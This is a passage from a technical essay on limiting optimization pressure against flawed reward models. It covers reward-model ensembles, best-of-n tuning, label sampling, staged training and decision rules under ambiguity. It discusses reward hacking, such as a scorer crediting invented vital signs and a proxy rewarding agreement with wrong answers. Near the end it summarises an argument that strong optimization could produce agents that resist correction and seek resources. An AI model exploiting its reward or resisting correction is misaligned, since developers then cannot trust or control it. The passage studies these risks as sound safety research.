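When β is very large, the penalty for changing the probabilities is so high that the adversary leaves them alone, and the effective reward is the average score. As β approaches zero, the penalty nearly disappears, and the adversary puts all the probability on the lowest score. If r is normally distributed, the effective reward is exactly the average minus the variance divided by 2β.

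Suppose eight of ten reward models score an answer 1, and the other two detect a problem and score it 0. The average is 0.8 and the variance is 0.16.

| β | Effective reward | Average minus variance/(2β) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.8 |

In the last row, the variance formula gives a score lower than any ensemble member's. Hahami and colleagues point out that no distribution over the ensemble's scores could justify this. They still recommend the variance formula for small ensembles, because a single low score can dominate the exact formula when β is small. The variance is also hard to estimate: with five reward models, the estimate's typical error is about 71 percent.

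The variance formula can also be justified without assuming normal distributions. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that if the adversary is penalized by chi-squared divergence instead of KL, and the penalty is strong enough, the worst case is exactly the average minus a multiple of the variance. In the ten-model example, this holds when β is at least 0.2. For smaller β, the adversary would have to give some scores a negative probability for the formula to hold.

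Hahami and colleagues set β equal to the weight on the KL penalty that keeps the policy near the reference policy. Optimizing against a single reward model would multiply an answer's probability under the reference policy by exp(r/β), before rescaling. With the effective reward, the multiplier is the harmonic mean of these factors, which stays low if even a few of them are low, whereas with the average score it is their geometric mean. Using one β for both purposes is convenient because developers have one fewer setting to tune, but Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the two weights do different jobs and need not be equal.

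The adversary also treats each answer separately, so when β is small, the formula can favour bland answers too much, as taking the lowest score for each answer does.

### Why the "Bayesian" version is optimistic

Hahami and colleagues derive a second effective reward, β·log E[exp(r/β)], which they describe as Bayesian. It is never below the average score. In the ten-model example, it is 0.98 when β is 0.1, so the low scores from two of the models have almost no effect. The formula seems to contradict the Bayesian rule, under which uncertainty alone neither raises nor lowers an option's value.

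The difference arises because their derivation conditions on the answer being "optimal". It borrows a method from reinforcement learning that shifts the rewards so that none is above zero, then treats exp(r/β) as the probability that an answer is optimal. If an answer's reward is uncertain, learning that it was optimal is evidence that its reward was high, so the method favours uncertain answers.

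A Bayesian who maximizes expected value has no such evidence. The training objective is the average reward minus a KL penalty, and the penalty doesn't depend on r, so averaging over the uncertainty just replaces r with its mean. In the example, the Bayesian effective reward is therefore 0.8 for every β. Hansen and Sargent explain that an expected-utility maximizer can combine uncertainty about models and uncertainty about outcomes into a single distribution without changing any choice. The optimistic formula follows from the assumed probability of being optimal, and most developers would have no reason to accept that assumption as a description of their goals.

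### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

In early experiments with ensembles of three to ten models, Coste and colleagues found that the two pessimistic rules reduced reward hacking, according to Hahami and colleagues. Eisenstein and colleagues, also in 2024, reached similar conclusions for best-of-n and reinforcement learning. But they warned that the members of an ensemble can share the same failures, and found that using the lowest score could work worse than using the average when the ensemble was small or its members were too similar.

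Shared errors are a basic limit on this approach, because disagreement measures only the errors that differ between models. Suppose each model's error has a part common to all the models, with a standard deviation of 0.8, and an individual part with a standard deviation of 0.6. Averaging ten models lowers the standard deviation of the error from 1 to 0.82. But the scores differ only through the individual parts, so an estimate based on their disagreement would put that standard deviation at just 0.19. If all the models learned from annotators who liked confident answers, they will all give a confident mistake a high score, and so will every rule in the previous table.

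Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that, under assumptions they call mild, training on the average of n reward models approaches the result of training on the true reward at a rate of 1/√n. Quadrupling the number of models would then halve the remaining gap. This convergence can't hold if the models share an error that affects which answers they favour, because their average would approach the true reward plus that error.

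Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, studied errors that differ between reward models. They trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, and the models still gave clearly different scores to a simple factual answer about who created Superman. Banerjee and colleagues then proposed penalizing changes to an answer's probability more heavily when its score is less certain.

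In an example with three possible answers, where the worst answer has the noisiest score, optimizing the scores without regard to noise left the policy worse than choosing at random 39 percent of the time. With the variance penalty, this happened 0.15 percent of the time. The penalized method is also provably never more likely than the ordinary one to end up below the reference policy, if the error on each answer is independent of the errors on all the others. That assumption rules out a general preference in the scores for long or confident answers.

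In their experiments with language models, Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 policies with each method in each setting. The true reward varied less from run to run with the variance penalty. However, some tests defined the true reward as the midpoint of a range that a language model gave for each answer. This definition made the proxy right on average, so those tests couldn't reveal a shared bias.

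Recent comparisons have had mixed results. Barla and colleagues improved on direct preference optimization by using the lowest of several learned scores. In Wang and colleagues' regret experiment, however, the penalized ensemble did worse than ordinary training. Ensembles probably help most when the errors come from limited data or randomness in training. Adding more models of the same kind won't protect against a flaw in the data they all learned from.

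### Plans that change once the data arrive

The main objection to ambiguity aversion is that people who follow it may make a plan and then want to abandon it for no good reason. For example, someone might bet on "black or yellow" in Ellsberg's urn, which wins with a chance of two thirds. After the draw, they learn that the ball isn't yellow and are allowed to switch their bet from black to red. Depending on the urn's mix of black and yellow balls, the chance of black is now between zero and two thirds, and the chance of red is between one third and one. Under maxmin, they switch to red because its lowest possible chance is higher.

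But switching whenever the ball isn't yellow amounts to betting on "red or yellow" from the start, and that bet guarantees only a one-third chance of winning. Someone who foresees this would rather not learn whether the ball is yellow, and might even pay to avoid it. This problem is called dynamic inconsistency. A Bayesian with one prior never has it, because the plan that is best before seeing the data is still best after updating on them.

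A developer who tests a proxy can face the same conflict. Suppose their test is right 99 percent of the time, they think the prior probability of severe error could be anywhere from 1 to 99 percent, and they want to minimize the largest average regret under any of those priors.

| When the developer decides | Pressure after a "mild" result | Pressure after a "severe" result | Largest average regret before the test |
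| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the test | 8.7 | 2.0 | 0.11 |
| After the test | 4.47 | 3.33 | 1.5 |

A "mild" result lowers the highest possible chance of severe error from 99 to 50 percent. Because 50 percent is still high, a developer who decides after seeing the result picks a pressure of 4.47, the same as with no test. Planning ahead works better because the adversary has to choose one prior for both test results. If the developer waits, the adversary can choose a different prior after each result.

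Aradillas Fernández, Montiel Olea and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification*, show that this conflict is common when the data don't fully determine which option is better. They consider a policymaker who has a study from one population and must decide what share of another population to treat. They use a single prior for the effect in the study population but no prior for how much the effect differs in the target population.

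For example, suppose the effect in the study population is equally likely to be 1 or −1, the effect in the target population may differ from it by up to 2, and the study's estimate has the right sign 90 percent of the time. A policymaker who minimizes regret after seeing a favourable estimate treats 75 percent of people. One who plans before seeing the estimate treats about 81 percent if it is favourable and 19 percent if it is unfavourable. The planner treats more people after a favourable estimate to make up for the cases where the estimate has the wrong sign. The largest average regret is 0.75 for the policymaker who plans ahead and 0.9 for the one who decides afterwards. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues don't recommend either approach over the other.

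One reply to the objection is to commit to a plan. The developer writes down the pressure for each test result before running the test and follows it, even if a different pressure looks better afterwards. This captures the full value of the test, but the developer has to ignore what their own rule would favor when they make the choice.

Another reply is to choose a set of priors for which the conflict can't arise. The set must combine every possible chance of each piece of news with every possible belief after it. In Ellsberg's urn, it would include a prior that combines a zero chance of yellow with a zero chance of black given that the ball isn't yellow. The lowest chance of winning the bet on "black or yellow" would then be zero, and the gambler would choose red both before and after the news. These choices are consistent, but the set ignores the fact that 60 of the 90 balls are black or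 yellow. *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification* makes consistency over time an explicit goal for rules that cover both ambiguity and misspecification.

Defenders of ambiguity aversion also question how much consistency matters. Formenti describes an argument by Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler that when the evidence doesn't support any particular prior, admitting this may be more rational than picking one just to be consistent. For example, a developer who is wrongly certain that every error is mild will never have to revise a plan, but will lose 15 whenever the error is severe.

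Committing in advance seems the best of these replies for planned tests, because the developer can estimate a test's accuracy beforehand and decide how to use each result. It helps less with unexpected evidence, such as a new way of exploiting the reward model, because the plan won't cover it.

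## Measuring the error and setting the allowance for it

Every rule that guards against a set of errors needs a number for the size of the set, such as the average harm h, the correlation r or the budget δ. If the number is too low, the true error may lie outside the set, and then the guarantee fails. If it is too high, the developer gives up improvement unnecessarily. Measurements can narrow the number down, but they are most informative about outputs like the ones people have checked, and optimization moves the model toward other outputs.

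### What a clean sample can rule out

Suppose people check 10,000 outputs from the reference policy and find no serious failures. If the failure rate were p, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)^10,000. This chance drops to 5 percent at p = 0.0003, so the developer can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is at most 0.0003. Whenever a check finds no failures, this 95 percent limit is about 3 divided by the number of outputs checked.

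If the developer now uses a quantilizer that samples only from the top 0.1 percent by proxy score, an output can become 1,000 times as likely. The failure rate could therefore be as high as 30 percent if all the failures score in the top 0.1 percent, which is plausible for failures that exploit the proxy. Only about 10 of the 10,000 checked outputs came from that range.

Lowering the limit to 1 percent in this way would take 300,000 clean outputs. It is much less work to generate 300,000 outputs, score them all with the proxy, and have people check only the top 300. If those are clean, the failure rate in the top 0.1 percent is at most 1 percent with the same confidence.

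Gui and colleagues proved a similar result for best-of-n. A flaw that affects only the top 0.1 percent of answers can change the average true value by at most 1 percent of its range at n = 10, but by up to 63 percent at n = 1,000. A test with 32 answers per prompt therefore can't show that n = 1,000 is safe. Gui and colleagues advise against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the number of answers tested.

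### Choosing which outputs to label

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, studied where a small number of labels does the most good. In their setting, the developer labels some outputs, uses the labels to correct the proxy, and trains against the corrected proxy with a KL penalty of weight λ. They proved that the result falls short of the best achievable penalized value by at most

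C × (variance of the remaining error) / (2λ).

The variance is over the distribution from which the developer drew the labelled outputs. C is the largest factor by which training on any plausible reward could make an output more likely than it was in that distribution. If the labelled outputs come from the reference policy and training can make some outputs 1,000 times as likely, C is at least 1,000.

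Their method, envelope sampling, makes C as small as possible. For each output, it finds the highest probability that any model trained on a plausible reward would give that output, then samples outputs for labelling in proportion to those probabilities. In practice, the developer trains a model against the uncorrected proxy, draws outputs from that model, and keeps the less probable ones more often. The developer still has to assume how far the true reward could be from the proxy, and Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually can't verify this assumption.

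In one test, a language model wrote clinical notes from transcripts of medical appointments, and a second model scored the notes for completeness. The scoring model gave credit even for invented vital signs. A stronger model, standing in for a physician, labelled eight notes, and another model used these labels to rewrite the scoring instructions. When the eight notes came from the untrained model, training raised the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs from 1.6 to 19.8 percent. When they came from envelope sampling, the share after training was 1.0 percent.

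The second test used trivia questions in which the user first stated a wrong answer and the proxy rewarded agreement with the user. Before training, the model gave the wrong answer only 3.1 percent of the time, so its samples rarely included the answers that the proxy overrated. Labelling all 116 possible answers took more than 14,000 draws from the untrained model, but only about 450 with envelope sampling. The method is much easier to apply here than with open-ended text because each question had only two possible answers.

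### An allowance that grows with KL

The regret-based training method in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* sets its budget with a pilot. Wang and colleagues generate some answers from the initial model and score them with both the proxy and a stronger reward model. The total difference per prompt gives a first guess at the budget. Because this guess describes only the initial model, they add a term that grows as training moves the model away from it:

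δ = δ₀ + α·KL.

Their justification is an inequality called the Donsker–Varadhan formula. Let e be the size of the proxy's error on an answer. For any positive number k,

average e under the new policy ≤ (1/k)·[KL + log(average of exp(k·e) under the reference policy)].

The developer can estimate the KL divergence from samples. The last term doesn't change during training, so Wang and colleagues treat it as a constant. But its value is unknown and can depend mostly on rare, large errors.

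Suppose the proxy is right except on 3 answers in 10,000, where it is off by 10 points. A pilot of 1,000 answers would miss all of these errors about 74 percent of the time, and the developer would then estimate the last term as zero. With k = 1 and a KL of 5, they would expect an average error of at most 5. But the last term is actually 2.0, which raises the bound to 7.0, and some policies with a KL of 5 have an average error of 6.9. If the rare errors were 20 points, the term would be 11.9, and for a heavy-tailed error it is infinite.

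The pilot also matters less as training continues. In the experiment, α was 10, so the growing term added about 320 to the budget at a KL of about 32, where the method performed best. Versions with a fixed budget used a default of 2.5 times the number of answers sampled per prompt, which would reach 320 only with 128 answers per prompt. By then the developer relies mainly on α, which Wang and colleagues tuned using the stronger reward model.

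### Locating the peak from scored samples

With best-of-n, a developer can skip the ambiguity set and estimate the best n directly. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, propose a method for this called HedgeTune. It first converts each proxy score to a percentile u among the reference policy's outputs, from 0 to 1. Let g(u) be the average true value of outputs at percentile u. The highest of n random percentiles has density n·u^(n−1), so the average true value of best-of-n is

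V(n) = ∫ g(u)·n·u^(n−1) du.

At the peak, a small change in n makes no difference to V. HedgeTune therefore solves

∫ g(u)·(1 + n·log u)·u^(n−1) du = 0

numerically and rounds n to the nearest whole number.

In one of their examples, g is proportional to u¹²(1 − u). The best answers are at about the 92nd percentile, where they are worth 1, and answers at the very top are worth nothing. An answer picked at random is worth 0.19 on average. With best-of-n, the average peaks at 0.68 when n is 12 or 13, then falls to 0.27 at n = 100 and 0.03 at n = 1,000.

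HedgeTune also works with two related samplers. Soft best-of-n draws n answers and picks one at random, with better odds for higher scores, so the developer can weaken the selection without changing n. Best-of-Poisson is best-of-n with a random number of answers. When scores are percentiles, its KL is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average score, so a developer can use it to find a good strength for a KL-penalized policy without training a separate model for each setting.

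Gui and colleagues proved that for best-of-n the true value V has no more turning points than g, so a developer can rely on a single peak in V only if g has a single peak. Khalaf and colleagues claim that V has at most one turning point for any bounded true reward, which is too strong. Suppose answers between the 50th and 90th percentiles and those in the top 0.1 percent are worth 1, and all others are worth 0. V(n) then rises to 0.61 at n = 3, falls to 0.05 at n = 45, and is back up to 0.63 at n = 1,000. HedgeTune's equation has two solutions here, one of them close to the worst n.

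HedgeTune found the peak in the u¹²(1 − u) example and when Khalaf and colleagues deliberately made a proxy misleading for its highest-scoring answers. In a more realistic test, they used a gold reward model and small proxies trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. A quarter of the labels were wrong in some runs. They found the best settings by ordinary search. When the gold score rose and then fell, this search found the peak, and soft best-of-n with a well-chosen strength stayed near it as n grew. When the proxy was misleading from the start, the unoptimized model was best. In some runs the gold score fell or stayed flat before rising at large n, so a developer who stopped at the first fall would have missed the improvement.

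The main practical difficulty with HedgeTune is that it needs true scores. The tests with trained proxies used 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. That required about 10 million gold scores, which a reward model can supply but people can't. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) extends the idea to tuning several weights with a small calibration sample, and notes that reference answers can replace gold scores for problems such as mathematics. A developer with few labels should concentrate them on answers near the percentile 1 − 1/n, because those answers largely determine whether increasing n further helps.

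Gui and colleagues used half of the data to choose a limit on n and the other half to measure its effect. In the six combinations of reward model and task where top-scoring answers were worse than average, the limit raised accuracy by 9.2 percentage points over best-of-32. Across all 65 combinations, the average improvement was 0.9 points. Ordinary ranking accuracy was almost as good as their measure of the top-scoring answers at predicting where a limit would help, so developers who have only ranking accuracy can still use it for this.

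### Uncertainty estimates from reward models

Some reward models output an uncertainty estimate with each score. A developer could use them to set a separate allowance for each answer without collecting new labels. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared four ways to produce these estimates: two kinds of ensemble, a method that switches off random parts of the network, and a Bayesian version of the network's last layer.

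No method was best throughout. The choice of starting model often mattered more than the choice of method, especially for the two methods that keep most of the network fixed. These did much better when the network had already been trained on about 26 million preference comparisons. Making the models larger brought diminishing returns, which the paper attributes to overconfidence.

On test comparisons, the predicted chance that people would prefer one answer to another was off by less than 10 percentage points on average. The upper and lower limits on that chance were wrong by less than 1 point. That error can be small just because the limits are far apart, since limits of 0 and 100 percent would never be wrong. *RewardUQ* therefore also measures how often the limits are close enough together to identify the preferred answer.

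All of these tests used existing answers. The paper deliberately left out training against the reward models, to keep the quality of the estimates separate from the effects of training. We therefore don't know whether the estimates stay accurate on the answers that optimization would select. They may not, since good calibration on past data didn't prevent large errors in the refugee-assignment simulations by Bastani and colleagues.

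### Asking for more preferences

If the uncertainty is about what people want, the developer can ask them. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, did this to decide how to allocate donor hearts. They described each outcome by several objectives, such as survival after a transplant and deaths on the waiting list, and assumed that people value a weighted sum of them. Each question presented two outcomes, and the answer ruled out all weights that would favour the rejected one.

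This took about 40 questions per person. A policy optimized for the combined weights achieved 95 percent of the best value possible in hindsight, compared with 66 percent for the current US policy. Needing so few questions depends largely on the assumption that each person's values are a weighted sum of the objectives. Zilberstein and colleagues proved that if people's values can be any increasing function of the objectives, the amount of information needed to find the best outcome can grow exponentially with the number of objectives, even for two people. Asking more questions also won't reveal an objective that is missing from the list.

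The developer also has to decide when to stop asking. Zilberstein and colleagues can certify the accuracy of the answer from the width of the remaining set of weights. Another test is the largest regret over the remaining set, which excludes uncertainty that wouldn't affect the choice.

In the running example, suppose c could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.25. Of two models trained at different pressures, the one trained at the higher pressure does better when c is less than 1 divided by the sum of the pressures. Comparing pressures of 4 and 6.5 therefore shows whether c is above or below 0.095. Either result reduces the largest regret from 1.53 to about 0.38, and each further well-chosen comparison divides it by four again.

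| Comparisons made | Largest regret |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.53 |
| 1 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.02 |

If running a comparison is as bad as a loss of 0.05, the developer should stop after three, because a fourth could reduce the loss by at most 0.02. The width of the range for c would be a poor guide to when to stop, because after the first comparison the range is 0.045 wide if c is low and 0.155 wide if c is high, but the largest regret is about the same.

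Each comparison requires two trained models and enough human judgments for a reliable answer. But these judgments cover optimized outputs, which are mostly absent from labeled samples of the reference policy.

### Raising the pressure in steps

A developer can also collect such judgments during optimization. The gains under mild and severe error differ by only 0.05 at a pressure of 0.5, but by 0.8 at a pressure of 2, which is safe under either error. If each human judgment measures the gain with a standard deviation of 2, telling the two errors apart with about a 2 percent chance of a mistake takes 25,600 judgments at a pressure of 0.5 but only 100 at a pressure of 2.

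The developer can train to a pressure of 2, collect 100 judgments, and then either stop or continue to 10. The largest average regret under this plan is 0.36, compared with 1.53 for the best single choice without measurements. A developer who doubts the formula can take smaller steps and go back when the measured gain falls. Under severe error, going past the peak at 2 to a pressure of 3 lowers the gain only from 1 to 0.75. The judgments should be new at each step, so that a lucky score doesn't carry over.

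Steps also help with failures that nobody has seen yet, if each step limits how much more likely any output can become. Going from the top 10 percent of outputs to the top 1 percent makes no output more than 10 times as likely. If 3,000 outputs at one level contain no failures, the failure rate is at most 0.1 percent at that level and at most 1 percent at the next. Before moving to the top 0.1 percent, the developer can check 3,000 outputs each from the reference policy, its top 10 percent and its top 1 percent. That takes 9,000 labels, while getting the same bound from the reference policy alone would take 300,000. When people can check outputs before they have any effect, labelling 300 from the final level is enough. Steps are therefore most useful for agents whose actions take effect immediately.

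Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) developed a more general method for such cases in *Conformal Policy Control*. The method uses data from a safe policy to decide how aggressively a new, untested policy may act, keeping the risk within a tolerance the user declares. The guarantee holds with finite data but requires an upper limit on the possible loss.

A small change in a training setting can cause a large change in behaviour. Suppose a trick has probability one in a trillion under the reference policy and scores 14 points higher than all other outputs, which score the same as each other. With a KL penalty of weight 1, the trained model uses the trick about once in a million outputs, so a check of 10,000 outputs would almost certainly miss it. If the developer halves the weight to 0.5, the model uses the trick 59 percent of the time. Doubling n in best-of-n can't cause such a jump,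 because it makes no output more than twice as likely. A developer should therefore judge the size of a step by how much it changes output probabilities, which can't be read directly from the KL weight or the training time.

Steps also fail when the evaluators can't see all the damage. If they notice only half of it in the running example, they measure a gain of d − (c/2)·d². The measured gain peaks at d = 1/c, where the true gain is zero. Under severe error, the developer would stop at a pressure of 4, believing the model had gained 2. More judgments or smaller steps wouldn't help, because every measurement has the same bias.

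When damage is permanent, measuring the error after a step comes too late to prevent it. Suppose each unit of pressure carries a 2 percent chance of an irreversible loss of 50, which is an expected loss of 1. In the running example, an extra unit of pressure always gains less than 1, so even the first step isn't worth taking. A record of safe steps provides little reassurance. Even if every step is equally risky, eight safe steps are compatible with a risk of disaster as high as 31 percent on the next, at 95 percent confidence.

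## What each rule does when the error model is wrong

Each of these rules relies on assumptions about the error that may be wrong. The true error may be milder or more severe than any the developer listed, and the gain may not follow the assumed curve. Some rules are much more sensitive to such mistakes than others.

### Errors that nobody listed

In the next table, the developer has listed c = 0.05 and c = 0.25 and gives them even odds where a rule needs probabilities. The values 0.02 and 1 are not on the list.

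| Rule | Pressure | Gain if c = 0.02 (not listed) | Gain if c = 0.05 | Gain if c = 0.25 | Gain if c = 1 (not listed) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximin | 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1 | −2 |
| Smooth ambiguity aversion (a = 1) | 2.45 | 2.3 | 2.15 | 0.95 | −3.6 |
| Bayesian with even odds | 3.33 | 3.1 | 2.78 | 0.56 | −7.8 |
| Minimax regret | 4.47 | 4.1 | 3.47 | −0.53 | −15.5 |

If c is 1, all four rules leave the model worse than the reference policy. Maximin guaranteed a gain of 1 only for the values of c on the list. If c is 0.02, every rule improves the model, but none gets a third of the 12.5 gain available at a pressure of 25.

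Maximin does worse when c is unexpectedly low, with a regret of 10.6 if c is 0.02 and 2.25 if c is 1. Minimax regret does worse when c is unexpectedly high, with a regret of 8.4 if c is 0.02 and 15.8 if c is 1.

A pressure of d improves on the reference policy as long as c is below 1/d. The maximin pressure is safe up to c = 0.5, twice the severe value on the list. The limit is 0.41 for the smooth rule, 0.30 for the Bayesian rule and 0.22 for minimax regret. Maximin always has this safety factor of two here, because the gain is a parabola in d that returns to zero at twice the pressure where it peaks. Minimax regret can do worse than the reference policy even when c is on the list. This happens at the severe value whenever that value is more than four times the mild one.

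### The assumption that matters most to each rule

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumptions | Maximin | Smooth (a = 1) | Bayesian | Minimax regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original list, even odds | 2 | 2.45 | 3.33 | 4.47 |
| Severe value is 1 instead of 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 2.24 |
| Mild value is 0.02 instead of 0.05 | 2 | 2.45 | 3.70 | 7.07 |
| Chance of severe error is 10% instead of 50% | 2 | 3.32 | 7.14 | 4.47 |

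Maximin depends only on the severe value, so quadrupling that value divides the pressure by four. The minimax regret pressure falls by half, because it depends on the square root of the severe value. The Bayesian pressure falls by a factor of 3.5 if the chance of severe error is 50 percent, but only by a factor of about two if the chance is 10 percent.

Minimax regret is the rule most sensitive to the mild value. Lowering that value to 0.02 raises the chosen pressure to 7.07, which would lose 5.4 under severe error. If the list includes c = 0, meaning that optimization never does harm, the possible gain is unlimited and every pressure has infinite regret. The rule then works only if the developer caps the pressure. A developer who uses minimax regret should therefore examine the best case on the list as carefully as the worst.

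For the Bayesian, the main input is the probability of severe error. The Bayesian pushes harder than minimax regret only if this probability is below 31 percent. In general, the dividing line is

1 / (1 + √(severe value / mild value)),

which drops to 18 percent if the severe value is 1. So neither rule is always the more cautious one. The smooth rule responds to the probability too, but less strongly, and it hardly responds to the mild value.

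The maximin choice also depends on payoffs that the developer can't affect, such as the supplier's promised payment under severe error, and the smooth rule's choice can too. These payoffs don't affect the Bayesian or minimax regret choices. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) proposes a regret-based rule partly for this reason, since the rule's worst case falls in states where the choice of policy matters.

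### What depends on the quadratic curve

The parabola describes best-of-n. In Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, the loss grows like d·log d instead of d². *EPIG-Tree* (2026), which proposes a way to train language models on branching samples of text, uses both forms. It says these terms are theoretically motivated and still need testing at larger scale.

Suppose the gain is d − b·d·log d, with b = 0.303 for mild error and b = 0.591 for severe error, which keeps the peaks at 10 and 2. The recommended pressures hardly change: maximin still gives 2, the Bayesian rule with even odds gives 3.45, and minimax regret gives 4.36. But under severe error the minimax regret choice now gains 0.57 instead of losing 0.53, because this curve doesn't return to zero until 2.7 times the pressure at its peak. So the harm minimax regret does when the true error is one of the cases it considered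 depends on the gain curve being a parabola.

The peak is also harder to locate with this curve. If the mild value of b is really 10 percent higher, the best pressure falls from 10 to 7.4. A 10 percent increase in c would lower it only to 9.1.

A limit on the damage can even reverse the order of the rules. Suppose the developer returns to the original parabola but can withdraw a bad model quickly enough that the loss never exceeds 1. A Bayesian with even odds now raises the pressure from 3.33 to 10, because gaining 5 or losing 1 averages 2, more than the previous best of 1.67. The other three choices stay the same. Maximin remains the most cautious rule in all these variations, because severe error lowers the gain at every pressure it might choose.

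### When more data cannot reveal the bias

A developer may also have plenty of data from judges whose bias is unknown. Suppose the developer has trained an optimized model and must decide what share of cases to send to it, with the rest going to the reference policy. Human judges estimate the model's gain with a standard error of σ, but they may overrate or underrate it by up to k. If their average estimate is 0.2 and k is 1, the true gain could be anywhere from −0.8 to 1.2, and collecting more judgments won't narrow that range. Economists call such a quantity partially identified.

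*Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2026) studies choices of this kind. It assumes that the estimates are normally distributed with a known amount of noise and that the payoff changes linearly with the share of cases.

They first proved that every rule is admissible, meaning that no other rule does at least as well in every state and better in some. This includes a rule that uses the new model only after terrible test results. Suppose the judges' average verdict is 0.2. A competing rule that sends more cases to the model does worse if the true gain is −0.8, and one that sends fewer does worse if the true gain is 1.2. To do at least as well in both states, the competitor must send the same average share of cases to the model. The same argument applies to every average verdict that could come from either a gain or a loss.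 With normal noise, only an identical rule matches the average share for all of these verdicts.

Maximin keeps the reference policy whatever the data, even if the estimated gain is 10 and k is 1, because any rule that sometimes uses the new model has a negative average gain in some state. If both models could be arbitrarily bad, every rule would typically be a maximin choice.

Minimax regret does use the data. If k is at most about 1.25σ, it sends every case to the new model when the estimate is positive and none when it is negative. For a larger k, Montiel Olea and colleagues found infinitely many minimax regret rules. One of them raises the share in a straight line from 0 at an estimate of −ρ to 1 at an estimate of ρ, where

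ρ = k·(1 − 2Φ(−ρ/σ))

and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another follows an S-shaped curve and never sends exactly all or none of the cases. With σ = 0.5 and k = 1, ρ is 0.94, and the two rules give these shares:

| Estimated gain | Straight-line rule | S-shaped rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 77% | 79% |
| 1 | 100% | 95% |

Both rules have a largest regret of k/2, or 0.5, and so does any mixture of them. Montiel Olea and colleagues favour the straight-line rule because it splits cases over the narrowest range of estimates. That rule also seems better after a clear result, because the worst case for both rules is an average verdict of exactly zero, which is no longer plausible once the estimate is well above zero. Opocher mentions that minimax results in general often depend on implausible states, and suggests updating the worst case after seeing the data.

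More judgments don't lower the largest regret below k/2, and they can make a simpler rule worse. If the developer uses the new model whenever the estimate is positive, the largest regret is 0.53 with σ = 0.5. With 25 times as many judgments, σ falls to 0.1 and the largest regret rises to 0.79. It rises because the noise happened to randomize the choice between the two models, and a precise but biased estimate no longer does.

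According to *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, Bayesian answers can be highly sensitive to the prior when the data can't settle the question.

The reason, according to this 2026 paper, is that some features of the model stay uncertain whatever the data show. For example, a developer who thinks the judges overrate the model by 0.3 on average will use it when a very precise estimate is above 0.3. A colleague who thinks they overrate it by 0.7 will wait until the estimate is above 0.7, and no number of judgments from the same judges will settle the disagreement.

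### How far this applies to a biased proxy

These results apply better to deciding whether to deploy a finished model than to choosing the pressure. Gain is curved in pressure, so some choices are clearly bad regardless of the data. A pressure of 1 is worse than 2 for both listed values of c, and choosing a pressure at random is worse than using the average pressure. The proof that every rule is admissible also requires noise that can take any value, or a similar condition. If the noise could never exceed 1, an estimate above 2 would prove that the gain was positive, and deciding by coin flip would then be a clear mistake.

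The minimax regret results assume the bias could be equally large in either direction. With an optimized proxy, overrating is more likely than underrating. A developer who thinks the judges overrate the model by between 0 and 2 can subtract 1 from the estimate and then use the rule with k = 1.

The developer still needs a limit on the bias, because without one the largest regret is infinite. With σ = 0.5 and k = 10, the developer sends only about 52 percent of cases to the new model when the estimated gain is 0.5.

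The developer can calculate how large k would have to be to change the decision, instead of guessing its value. If the estimated gain is 0.5 and σ is 0.5, the straight-line rule sends every case to the new model as long as k is at most 0.73. A bias of 0.5 would cancel the estimated gain, so minimax regret allows a somewhat larger bias than a requirement that the gain stay positive after subtracting the largest bias. It may be easier to judge whether a bias of 0.73 is plausible than to name the largest possible bias.

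### Can developers locate the turning point in advance?

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can know how heavy the tail of the error is or where optimization starts to do harm, because nobody can write the true objective as a formula. Human preferences are vague and depend on context, so the training objective differs from what people want. A trained model also never fully satisfies its training objective, because its network can represent only some functions, its data are limited, and training stops before reaching the optimum.

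Maier and colleagues consider harm a plausible default under strong optimization. They argue that strong optimization would favour AI agents that resist correction and pursue instrumental goals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources, which help with almost any other goal. People could then lose control permanently. They conclude that developers need a principled way to limit optimization, either by stopping early or by restricting what the model can represent.

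The claim about the default is weaker than the rest because it relies mainly on the error having a heavier tail than the true value. Even a heavy-tailed error does no harm on average unless it depends on the true value. In simulations by Karwowski and colleagues, about a fifth of runs showed a drop. The simulations are too small for us to infer much about general-purpose AI, but they don't suggest that harm is the normal result.

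The claim about location is right if "in advance" means before anyone has checked outputs at that level of pressure. Suppose the gain follows the mild curve up to a pressure of 3, where the model finds an exploit and the gain drops to −20. Every measurement below 3 would match the mild curve, and both the Bayesian with even odds and the minimax regret developer would choose a pressure above 3.

However, people can judge an answer without having a formula for what they want, so a developer can often find the turning point by optimizing and measuring the results. Khalaf and colleagues did this using known true scores. When they made a proxy misleading for only the top 5 percent of answers, choosing the right selection strength raised the true reward by about 10 percent over ordinary best-of-n, starting at around 50 samples. Measuring doesn't help when the damage is permanent or the evaluators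 can't see it, and the argument about losing control concerns those cases.

The argument also doesn't determine where the limit should be. Stopping early to leave a safety margin requires some idea of where the danger begins. If the developer has none, a drop at a pressure of 0.1 is as possible as one at 10, and no positive pressure is safe.

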